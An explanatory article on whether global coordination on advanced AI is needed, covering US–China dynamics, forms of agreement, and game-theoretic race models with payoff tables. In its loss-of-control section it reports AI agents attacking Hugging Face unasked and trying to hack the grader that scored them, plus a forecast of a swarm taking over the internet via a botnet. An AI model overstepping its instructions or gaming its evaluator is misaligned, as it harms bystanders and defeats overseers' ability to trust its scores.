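# Global coordination on advanced AI: whether it is needed, what it would take, and why awareness of the stakes matters

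## What does global coordination on advanced AI mean?

Global coordination on advanced AI means agreement among governments and AI developers on how to build, test, use or hold back the most capable AI systems. The agreement may be as slight as a telephone line on which two capitals warn each other of accidents, or as sweeping as a treaty that forbids a whole class of machine. Its subject is frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them. Several of those companies aim at superintelligence: AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. (Since 2026 the Trump administration has also used "super intelligence" for AI in general, a much looser sense than the one researchers give the word.)

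People who argue for coordination usually make two claims. The necessity claim is that no company or country can manage the gravest risks of advanced AI alone, so states and developers must agree on limits. The awareness claim is that they will agree only once leaders and publics grasp what is at stake. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* makes a version of the necessity claim, saying that slowing AI enough for safety work to keep up will take significant cooperation between rival companies and rival nations. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, illustrates the problem of awareness by comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings* whom two hobbits try to rouse while an army cuts down his forest.

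Even if coordination is necessary, it is not sufficient. If Washington and Beijing signed a strict limit on advanced AI tomorrow, but nobody used the time to learn how to control the systems, the agreement would only delay the danger. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spend it on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their makers intend. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

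Awareness may not be enough either. A president may understand the danger and still race because he fears his rival more, so such a case would not refute the awareness claim. That claim would be false if leaders agreed on strict limits without much grasp of the danger, and the necessity claim would be false if the gravest risks could be managed without any agreement.

### What getting advanced AI right would involve

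The first risk on Amodei's list is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. He treats the summer 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a warning. A swarm of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that OpenAI was testing attacked targets without being asked to and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar tendencies could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is a forecast by someone who runs one of the AI companies. In the incident itself, agents overstepped their instructions, which is much less serious than a lasting loss of control.

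Two other dangers are misuse by people and the concentration of power in too few hands. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, raised both when they briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Amodei warned of biological weapons, while Altman said that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. The signatories of the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Richard Branson, oppose handing absolute power to technology companies and want the public to share in the prosperity from AI, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

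Economists have taken up this last aim, sharing the benefits. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) describes "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement from July 2026 signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates. The signatories expect a transformation that may be larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution, and they want governments and industry to steer the technology towards complementing workers instead of replacing them.

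These aims depend on other countries to different degrees. A government can tax AI profits and support displaced workers at home without any other country's agreement. Its laws cannot stop a developer abroad from losing control of a system that spreads over the internet, or someone abroad from designing a pathogen. The claim that global coordination is necessary is therefore strongest for loss of control and misuse. The aims can also conflict, since a small group that kept frontier AI under tight control might lower the risk of an accident while concentrating power in its own hands. Chinese critics made roughly this complaint about Amodei's plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* cites writers at the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, who saw the plan as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly and shut China out of AI governance.

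### Forms of coordination, from weakest to strongest

At a minimum, governments can exchange information. One way is an incident channel, an agreed line through which they warn each other of serious AI accidents or attacks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, applauds the White House for taking steps towards one with China. A government that joins such an arrangement gives up some secrecy about its failures but remains free to build whatever it likes.

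Common standards are a more demanding form of coordination, in which the parties agree on which tests a model must pass before release and who runs them. In September 2026 the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which 22 leaders endorsed. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the leaders want mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluators with real access, and perhaps a new UN institution to set standards and enable verification, in which parties check one another's compliance. At present each company largely sets its own standards. According to The Korea Times' opinion article *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model requires extra caution, but they have no common benchmark.

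An agreed prohibition bars every party from doing a particular thing. The United States and China already have a narrow one. The Korea Times reports that in November 2024 the two governments agreed that they should not delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. Amodei would add a ban on uses such as making biological weapons, which he considers the most feasible of the agreements he discusses. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports that he thinks shared testing before release would be harder to obtain. A stronger obligation is therefore not always harder to agree on. This may be because a narrow ban forbids only what neither government much wanted to do, whereas joint testing exposes each country's best commercial work to a rival's inspectors.

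Amodei thinks it would be even harder to set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Such a limit is the central case of pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains, without a full halt, so that safety work can keep up. Daniel Eth, an AI safety researcher quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to declining to attach a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until somebody can switch the engine off.

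The technology critic Ed Zitron complained, in MyJoyOnline's *Questions mount over what an AI 'slowdown' would look like*, that nobody had given a substantive account of what "slowdown" means. He had a point, because even the two companies that talk most about limits are proposing different things. Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026) distinguishes OpenAI's wish to limit how powerful superintelligence can become from Anthropic's wish to pace development, and a developer could respect either limit while breaking the other.

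The strongest form of coordination is a halt, and proposals for one also vary in scope. In his September 2026 *Statement* on the UN meetings, Anthony Aguirre, who leads the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, demanded that every country stop the development of the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that an international prohibition is the only solution, because no technical method in sight would keep humans in control of systems vastly more capable than themselves. Such a ban would still leave today's chatbots in use. A pause on all frontier development would go further, but TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* notes that Amodei mentions one only to call it unlikely. By November he was also calling a pause undesirable, since he believes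 that developers can build AI safely and that authoritarian states must not get there first.

### Who would have to take part

The most important governments for global coordination on advanced AI are those of the United States and China. Alberto describes President Trump and President Xi as each holding one key. The Korea Times reports that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union about 5 per cent, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover about 90 per cent.

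The companies matter because they have the models, the staff and most of the knowledge of what goes wrong. Alberto thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic now dominate and that others will struggle to catch them. Google, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers would dispute that, and an agreement that left them out would give them a chance to overtake. But companies cannot settle everything among themselves. Amodei concedes that some of the coordination he wants between rivals is legally difficult and needs government support. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert said that getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than the Cold War negotiations over nuclear arms treaties, which included no private firms.

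A third group supplies compute, the processing that developers use to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Nvidia, in the United States, designs many of the chips that train frontier models. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the advanced ones, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the chips' finest circuits. Few industries depend on so few suppliers, so anyone who wants to limit frontier AI needs the cooperation of these firms or of the governments that license their exports.

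The 22 leaders who backed the September call govern or represent Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the European Union, among others, but not the United States or China. Most of the signatories could not train a rival frontier model, yet an escaped system or an engineered disease would harm their citizens as much as anyone else's. They can control companies' access to their markets, and Aguirre urges them to shut out those that fail basic safety requirements.

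"Global" can mean that the risk is global, in which case an agreement among the few who control the chips and the models might deal with it. It can also mean that all states take part, which gives those who bear the risk a say in the terms but makes the negotiation slower and adds many more parties. The case for the small group depends on it staying small, which is not assured. *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* (Das, 2025) reports OpenAI's estimate that the cost of a given level of machine intelligence falls about fortyfold a year. If training costs fell at a similar rate, many more developers would soon join today's leaders, and a pact among those leaders would need to admit or restrain them.

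### Two games and a kind of knowledge

Much of the argument about AI races uses ideas from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In this debate, a race is a competition in which each developer or state gives up some safety for speed because it fears being overtaken.

Many people see such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by not holding back, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both hold back. For example, suppose two bakers on the same street would both like to close on Sundays to rest. Each would gain customers by opening if the other closed, and lose customers by closing if the other opened, so both open.

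In an assurance game, or stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if it is confident that the other will do the same. For example, two friends plan to climb a hill before dawn. Each would rather climb together than sleep, but would rather sleep than wait alone in the dark. Neither has any reason to cheat, so the plan fails only if one of them doubts that the other will turn up.

Confidence of that sort often depends on common knowledge, which is a fact that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. Every singer in a choir may privately think that the conductor takes a piece too fast, but keep up because they believe the others approve. Slowing down together becomes easy only when one of them says so aloud in rehearsal, because they then learn what the others think and that the others have heard it too.

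People disagree about whether each AI power would keep racing even if its rivals paused, or would pause if it trusted them to do the same. The first situation requires a rule with a penalty attached, while the second requires a promise that rivals can believe. In a report carried by MyJoyOnline, everyone the correspondent spoke to said that rivals would not pause if their own company did, which reminded her of nuclear disarmament, when nobody wanted to go first. That complaint is consistent with either situation. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" fits the first. Amodei is closer to the second when he argues, as The Times of Israel reports, that a country gives up relatively little by going from extremely fast to only somewhat fast.

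### How the idea developed

The best-known early version of the idea is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), written when nobody knew how to build the machines it described. Bostrom argued that developers in a race would skimp on safety to finish first, and that collaboration would reduce the haste, leave more resources for safety work and spread the benefits more fairly.

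In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, along with many academics. The statement proposed no measures, so people could sign it whether they wanted a treaty or only more research. According to the MyJoyOnline report, many people still thought of the most serious threats as science fiction when Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November.

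Later appeals proposed specific measures. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute gathered signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it was safe and strong public support for it. The Pro-Human declaration repeated the demand in March 2026. OpenAI's recommendations in November 2025 were milder. Das reports that the company called for shared safety principles among frontier labs and ways to reduce race dynamics, and that it treated slowing down to study self-improving systems as a question to be decided globally. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter followed in the summer of 2026, with support from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* identifies three premises in the letter, and a reader could accept the first two but reject the third: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing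 so would pose serious risks, and an option to slow down is a good way to address those risks.

By September, people were paying attention to the appeals. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that AI could annihilate humanity, and Amodei's first essay followed within days. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin credits a series of incidents and warnings with moving a once-abstract risk to the centre of public debate, though he thinks the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that Beijing dismissed the calls as a Cold War tactic. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is more hopeful about what awareness can do, arguing that political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world, and that there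 are many precedents for effort on the scale required where will is strong.

The heads of AI companies know the systems better than most people, but they also stand to gain from rules that bind their competitors. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) summarises a post that OpenAI published at the end of November 2026. In it, OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost", and was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs followed comparable standards.

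## Why might careful developers acting alone not be enough?

A developer that takes every precaution makes its own systems safer. According to the necessity claim, the gravest risks would remain all the same, and the argument for this has four premises:

1. Several companies or states can build dangerously capable AI.
2. Precautions slow down whoever takes them.
3. One developer's disaster harms people in other countries.
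4. No single company or government can make the others take care.

If all four are true, a careful developer loses ground to careless ones, suffers from their mistakes and cannot stop them.

### How well the premises hold

Several companies are already close to the top of the field. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines models' scores on many tests into one index. In late May 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 159 on it, and the best from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta scored 157, 156 and 155. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, noted in November 2025 that more Chinese companies were reaching the front rank of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nobody has settled how capable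 a model must be to count as dangerous, so the claim that several companies will be able to build one is partly a short-term forecast. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos as the first model to raise serious national security concerns, and reports that people expect a Chinese equivalent within months.

The premise that safety work slows developers down holds for testing, since a company that spends three months testing a model releases it three months later. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft study of races between states, gives a Cold War example of trading safety for performance. President Eisenhower let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion without waiting for his order, because an attack might cut communications. He knew that this made an accidental war more likely.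 Some safety work pays for itself, though, because customers prefer an AI system that does what they ask. The premise applies only to the precautions that do not.

Harm from earlier technologies has crossed borders. Stafford and colleagues mention criminals who stole and used cyberweapons developed by the US government, putting people around the world at risk. They also tried a version of their model in which a disaster hurts only the state that causes it. Their main results still held, because the prize for winning is enough to make states reckless. So a race can be dangerous even without shared harm. Shared harm gives bystanders a stake in the race and gives racers another reason to hurry, since they want to win before somebody else causes a disaster.

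The strength of the last premise depends on who is acting. A company can do little about its rivals beyond persuading them and setting an example. Most governments can bind only the companies on their own soil or in their own markets. The United States may be an exception, because American firms design so many of the chips that everyone needs. 80,000 Hours puts American computing power at roughly 16 times China's and argues that China could not keep up without American help.

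### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this argument, in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works, so if the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

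A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity, or how much the team dislikes losing. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ represents how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When μ is large, the differences in skill are usually bigger than anything a team could gain by skimping on safety.

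In a Nash equilibrium, each team's safety level is such that no team would gain by changing its own level alone. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it wins, its AI is now more dangerous by ε, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*), and if μ is at least *en*, the teams choose complete safety.

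Safety therefore falls as enmity rises and as the number of teams grows. The number matters because a team with many rivals seldom expects to win, and so seldom expects to suffer from its own carelessness. With μ set at 2, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
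| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety if it is weak. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the second best. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to *s* − Δ. Its expected utility would then be *s* − Δ from winning, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) from letting the leader win, so overtaking is attractive whenever *s* is higher than Δ/*e*. The leader must therefore keep its safety level no higher than Δ/*e*. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 1 allows the leader to be completely safe, while a lead of 0.1 limits it to a safety level of 0.1, which means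 a 90% chance of disaster.

There are exceptions. When skill and enmity both matter little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. And if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams reduce the danger, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Drawing on later models, Trager (2024) adds in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* that a team that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability, and a team that discovers it is far behind may give up. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy also makes trust harder to build, which hinders any agreement that depends on trust.

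The percentages in the table are illustrations, not forecasts. The model assumes that any team can make its system completely safe by giving up one unit of score, whereas nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system safe, however much they give up. It also assumes that the first success determines the whole outcome. But greater enmity never lowers the risk in the model, whatever values are chosen, and extra teams raise it in most situations. Both results support the view that a team's precautions depend on the competition it faces as well as on its good intentions.

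### When safety advances do not lower the total risk

When precautions are burdensome, research could make them less burdensome or more effective, but Stafford and colleagues show how this remedy can fail. In their model, two states learn about a risky technology over time and choose in each period whether to wait or deploy it. A state that deploys can use the most powerful version it can build or a weaker version it understands better. Deploying the powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states.

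In one of their worked cases, where enmity is fairly low, the weaker state holds back its most powerful version if that version has a 17–20% chance of causing a disaster each time it is used. If researchers bring the risk just below 17%, both states deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage, and the race becomes more likely to end in disaster even though each use is safer. This effect is known as risk compensation. Once both states are deploying their most powerful versions, further safety advances lower the total risk.

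The effect depends on how hostile the states are. Bitter rivals deploy their most powerful systems even when the risk is high, so a safety advance reduces their caution less. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share partial results until the risk has fallen substantially. In their example, major militaries have held back from fielding fully autonomous weapons for fear of terrible mistakes, and a modest safety improvement might persuade governments that the weapons were safe enough while large risks remained.

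*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that when rivals are very hostile and the state that is behind is fairly capable, that state will cut corners for a chance of winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. When rivals are less hostile, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, it waits, and the shared risk is lower while the gap lasts. A close race is therefore not always the most dangerous kind, which complicates the lesson that Armstrong and colleagues drew from the gap between the top two teams. Neither paper tests its model on real AI programmes, and the two define the end of the race differently.

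### What one developer's restraint achieves

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that only the winner's safety matters. It may be more realistic to assume that several companies build dangerous systems one after another, and that any of them could cause a catastrophe. If five developers each have an independent 5% risk of causing one, the chance that all five avoid it is 0.95⁵, or about 77.4%, so the total risk is about 22.6%. If one developer abstains, it eliminates its own risk, but the total falls only to about 18.5%. If all five instead halved their risk to 2.5%, the total would fall to about 11.9%.

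The developer most likely to abstain is probably also the most careful. If it had a risk of 1% and the other four had 6% each, its withdrawal would lower the total risk only from 22.7% to 21.9%.

This arithmetic can overstate or understate the benefit of abstaining. The risks may not be independent, because companies use similar methods and could share the same flaw. In the extreme case, where either all the developers fail or none do, the total risk is 5% with four developers or five, so abstaining achieves nothing. But the others might also race less hard once a competitor leaves. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with μ at 2, full enmity and no information, going from five teams to four lowers the risk from 60% to 50%.

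A developer might pause instead of leaving for good. If one American company stopped for a year while the rest continued, a domestic competitor would probably overtake it well before a Chinese company did. On Epoch AI's index, the four leading American companies were only about four points apart in May 2026, half the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones.

Suppose every American company paused for a year. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models, which were mostly Chinese, lagged the best closed models by an average of four months. It measured the lag each day by finding the last date when the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. If developers elsewhere kept up their pace, they would catch up after four months and be ahead for the other eight.

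Four months is probably too low. The estimate rises to six if the open model must score higher than the one it is catching up to. Open models also tend to do worse on tests with private questions, and American companies do not always release their best systems. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, on tests it had chosen in advance and placed it about eight months behind, although DeepSeek's own figures implied about two. *How far behind are open models*, which compares models on 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, which is still less than a year.

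Estimates of the American lead over China have also shifted since May. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the supposed American lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

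Distillation also affects how long a pause could last. Anthropic says that Chinese developers have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in export controls and by distilling American models on a large scale. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in the claim. But if the claim is right, followers would slow down once the leader stopped releasing new models for them to copy, and the leader could pause for longer than the measured gap implies before they caught up. Nobody knows how much longer, because no leader has stopped for long enough to find out.

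### How the replies hold up in 2026

Some critics argue, with good evidence, that few companies are at the frontier, so there aren't several actors to worry about. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks, so the gap remained in one of the most dangerous areas. Money for computing is scarce too. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu together. Kyle Chan told a House committee in written testimony that Chinese policymakers and industry care more about efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines than about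 racing to human-level AI.

This reply describes the frontier accurately, but whether a model is dangerous depends on what it can do, not on how it ranks against other models. If a frontier model can help someone attack a power grid, a follower's model will be able to do the same some months later, even though better models will exist by then. If that model's weights were released openly, anyone could use it. The reply is stronger if the first company to automate AI research would gain a permanent lead, because the followers would then matter much less and the main danger would be the leader's own haste.

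Another reply is that safety methods spread to rivals, so a careful developer protects everyone by publishing what it learns. This challenges the premise that safety slows a developer down. It works for methods that take little time or money, or that improve the product, because rivals have their own reasons to adopt them. It does little for long testing or for holding back a finished model, because these delay any developer that does them. Sharing safety methods may also lead developers to take more risks, but this is less of a worry between bitter rivals, and relations between Washington and Beijing may be bad enough for sharing to help. *The IAEA Solution* considers a bargain in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself, but when the rewards of being first are high, it works only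 for some sizes of gap between the two. Because the pact is itself an agreement, it supports the case for coordination.

The most serious reply is that a leader with a wide margin can slow down safely. On this view, precautions take time, but the leader has enough of it because nobody else can reach dangerous capability before the margin runs out. The formula for the leader's safety in *Racing to the Precipice* supports this, since doubling the lead doubles how safe the leader can be, up to complete safety. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. On the estimates for 2026, this would allow several months, which is useful but less than a year. Several American companies also share the lead, so none of them can use it to slow down without an understanding with the others.

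A government could try to widen the lead, which would challenge the premise that nobody can restrain the rest alone. Anthropic thinks that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the loopholes in export controls and stopping distillation. That would be enough for a one-year pause if the measures worked and the laggard did not become the frustrated, reckless kind that Stafford and colleagues describe. Somebody would also have to decide when the lead was large enough to use. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and no one had a clear answer. Qian inferred from the policies that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better", which sets no point at which to start slowing down.

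## How does awareness of the stakes change the choice to race?

"Awareness of the stakes" can mean understanding how dangerous advanced AI could be, which gives a government a reason to hold back, or how much power it could bring, which gives a government a reason to hurry. One briefing may convince the same leaders of both. A small game between two states helps separate these beliefs and show how much each one matters.

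### A game between two states

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. If both restrain themselves, each gets 4, the value of carrying on with the AI it already has. If only one races, it wins and gets 10, while the other gets −5. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 2.5 on average. Racing can also cause a catastrophe that costs each state C, whichever of them is to blame. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if one state races and 15% if both do. A's payoffs are then:

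| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 4 | −5 − 0.10C |
| A races | 10 − 0.10C | 2.5 − 0.15C |

If B restrains itself, A does better to do the same when C is above 60 (4 > 10 − 0.10C). If B races, A does better to restrain itself only when C is above 150 (−5 − 0.10C > 2.5 − 0.15C). B faces the same choice.

So the game is a prisoner's dilemma when C is below 60 and an assurance game when C is between 60 and 150. Above 150, restraint is better for a state whether or not its rival races.

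The numbers are invented. The technology is the same in both cases, and only C, how bad the states think a catastrophe would be, changes. Each state would break a promise of restraint when C is 50 but has a reason to keep it when C is 100.

Alarm also reduces how much A needs to trust B before holding back. At C = 70, A should hold back only if it is at least 80% sure that B will too. At C = 100 it needs to be about 38% sure, and at C = 140 only about 6%.

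These results assume that one state's restraint makes the world somewhat safer even if the other races. Some writers doubt that. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for what a state gains by deploying first:

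(1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Here π is the chance that the AI does what its makers intend, *V* is its economic value, *S* is the share of the market that goes to whoever comes second, *D* is the damage from a global catastrophe and *I* is the investment. A state that waits will also suffer *D* if its rival's system fails. If the state is sure that its rival will deploy, and thinks the rival's system is about as risky as its own, then its risk of suffering *D* is about the same whether it waits or deploys, so *D* drops out of the decision.

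The two-state game gives the same result if the chance of catastrophe is 15% whether one state races or both do. Restraint is then never the better reply to a racing rival, however large C is. But even in this more pessimistic version, the game is an assurance game for every C above 40, so two states that feared catastrophe that much would keep a pact they trusted.

### When the prize grows

If C stays at 100 but the prize for winning rises from 10 to 20, the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. When B restrains itself, A gets 4 by doing the same and 10 by racing. When B races, A gets −15 by holding back and −7.5 by racing. Racing is therefore better for A in both cases. A fears the catastrophe as much as before, but because it now believes the prize is bigger, it would honour a pact only if it put C above 160.

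In this game, a state that races alone is sure of the prize but has only a one in ten chance of causing the catastrophe, so each extra point of prize offsets ten extra points of C. Suppose an expert persuades both governments that AI will be twice as powerful as they thought, which doubles both the prize and C. This moves them towards restraint only if C was already more than ten times the prize. If C was 70 and the prize 10, doubling both turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

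The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a 2024 argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He said that if both governments understood AI well enough to take the safety risk seriously, they would also realise that a few months' delay could leave them behind for good. He concluded that any arms control agreement would be very unstable. If he is right, campaigns to raise awareness may backfire, because it is hard to teach a president about the danger of AI without also teaching him what his country could gain by winning the race.

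The forum post's reply uses a simpler game. Winning has a value of W, losing −W, doom −D, and neither side building 0. A side that builds alone has a probability *q* of causing doom, so building alone is worthwhile only if (1 − *q*)W is more than *q*D. The game is therefore an assurance game whenever *q* is above a threshold of W/(W + D). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. It reaches 50% only if doom is no worse than winning is good. Aschenbrenner's leaders could therefore believe the prize is large and still prefer a pact, as long as they thought the possible catastrophe was much larger.

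The post also notes that the crossover doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose. The same is true of the two-state game. If the harm from losing were 15 instead of 5, a state would still want to join a trustworthy pact at any C above 60, because a rival that keeps the pact cannot beat it. But at C = 100, it would have to be about 65% sure that its rival would keep the pact, instead of 38%. So fear of a rival's victory makes a pact harder to rely on, but it doesn't remove the wish for one, as hope of one's own victory can.

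People who want restraint therefore have two ways to change a government's mind. They can persuade it that the danger is greater or that the prize is smaller. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, takes the latter course. He thinks Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world is "more asserted than demonstrated", and asks what the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. A better model doesn't by itself produce drones, which also require minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further and argues that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work.)

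The risk would probably also not stay at 10% if the prize doubled. A system powerful enough to let its owner dominate other states would probably be harder to control than a weaker one. If the chance of catastrophe doubled along with the prize, to 20% with one racer and 30% with two, the game at C = 100 would be an assurance game again. Awareness of the prize leads to racing mainly when leaders assume that an AI able to overpower their enemies would always obey its owner.

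### Four regimes in a published model

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed, reaches similar conclusions with a more detailed model. Most of its authors work at KU Leuven in Belgium. Its authors also include Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

Two states each choose to race or to pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its superintelligence, while there is no such risk if a pausing state wins. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and both states lose *C* in a catastrophe. The winner's advantage *W* runs from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. *C* can be greater than 1, because a catastrophe may be much worse than a win is good.

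Two other parameters determine who wins. The capability gap Δ is the leader's advantage over the laggard, and σ is the amount of uncertainty. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 on it, because safety work slows the rival down.

Let *p* be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and let *B* be 0.15/σ. The state will pause alongside a pausing rival if

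*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−*B*))*p* − 1

and will pause even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^*B* − 1)*p* − 1.

The leader and the laggard have different values of *p*, so they have different thresholds, and the combinations produce four regimes. With *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas give these ranges of *C*:

| Regime | What happens | No gap | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | below 1.6 | below 1.4 |
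| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | 1.6 to 8.9 | never |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | above 8.9 | above 3.6 |

Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma, and Trust is the assurance game. Subversion, which has no counterpart in the two-state game between equals, occurs when the leader is confident enough to pause alone and the laggard sees a chance to overtake. With these settings, the trust problem disappears once the gap exceeds about 0.13, but a laggard that fears catastrophe too little will exploit the leader's caution.

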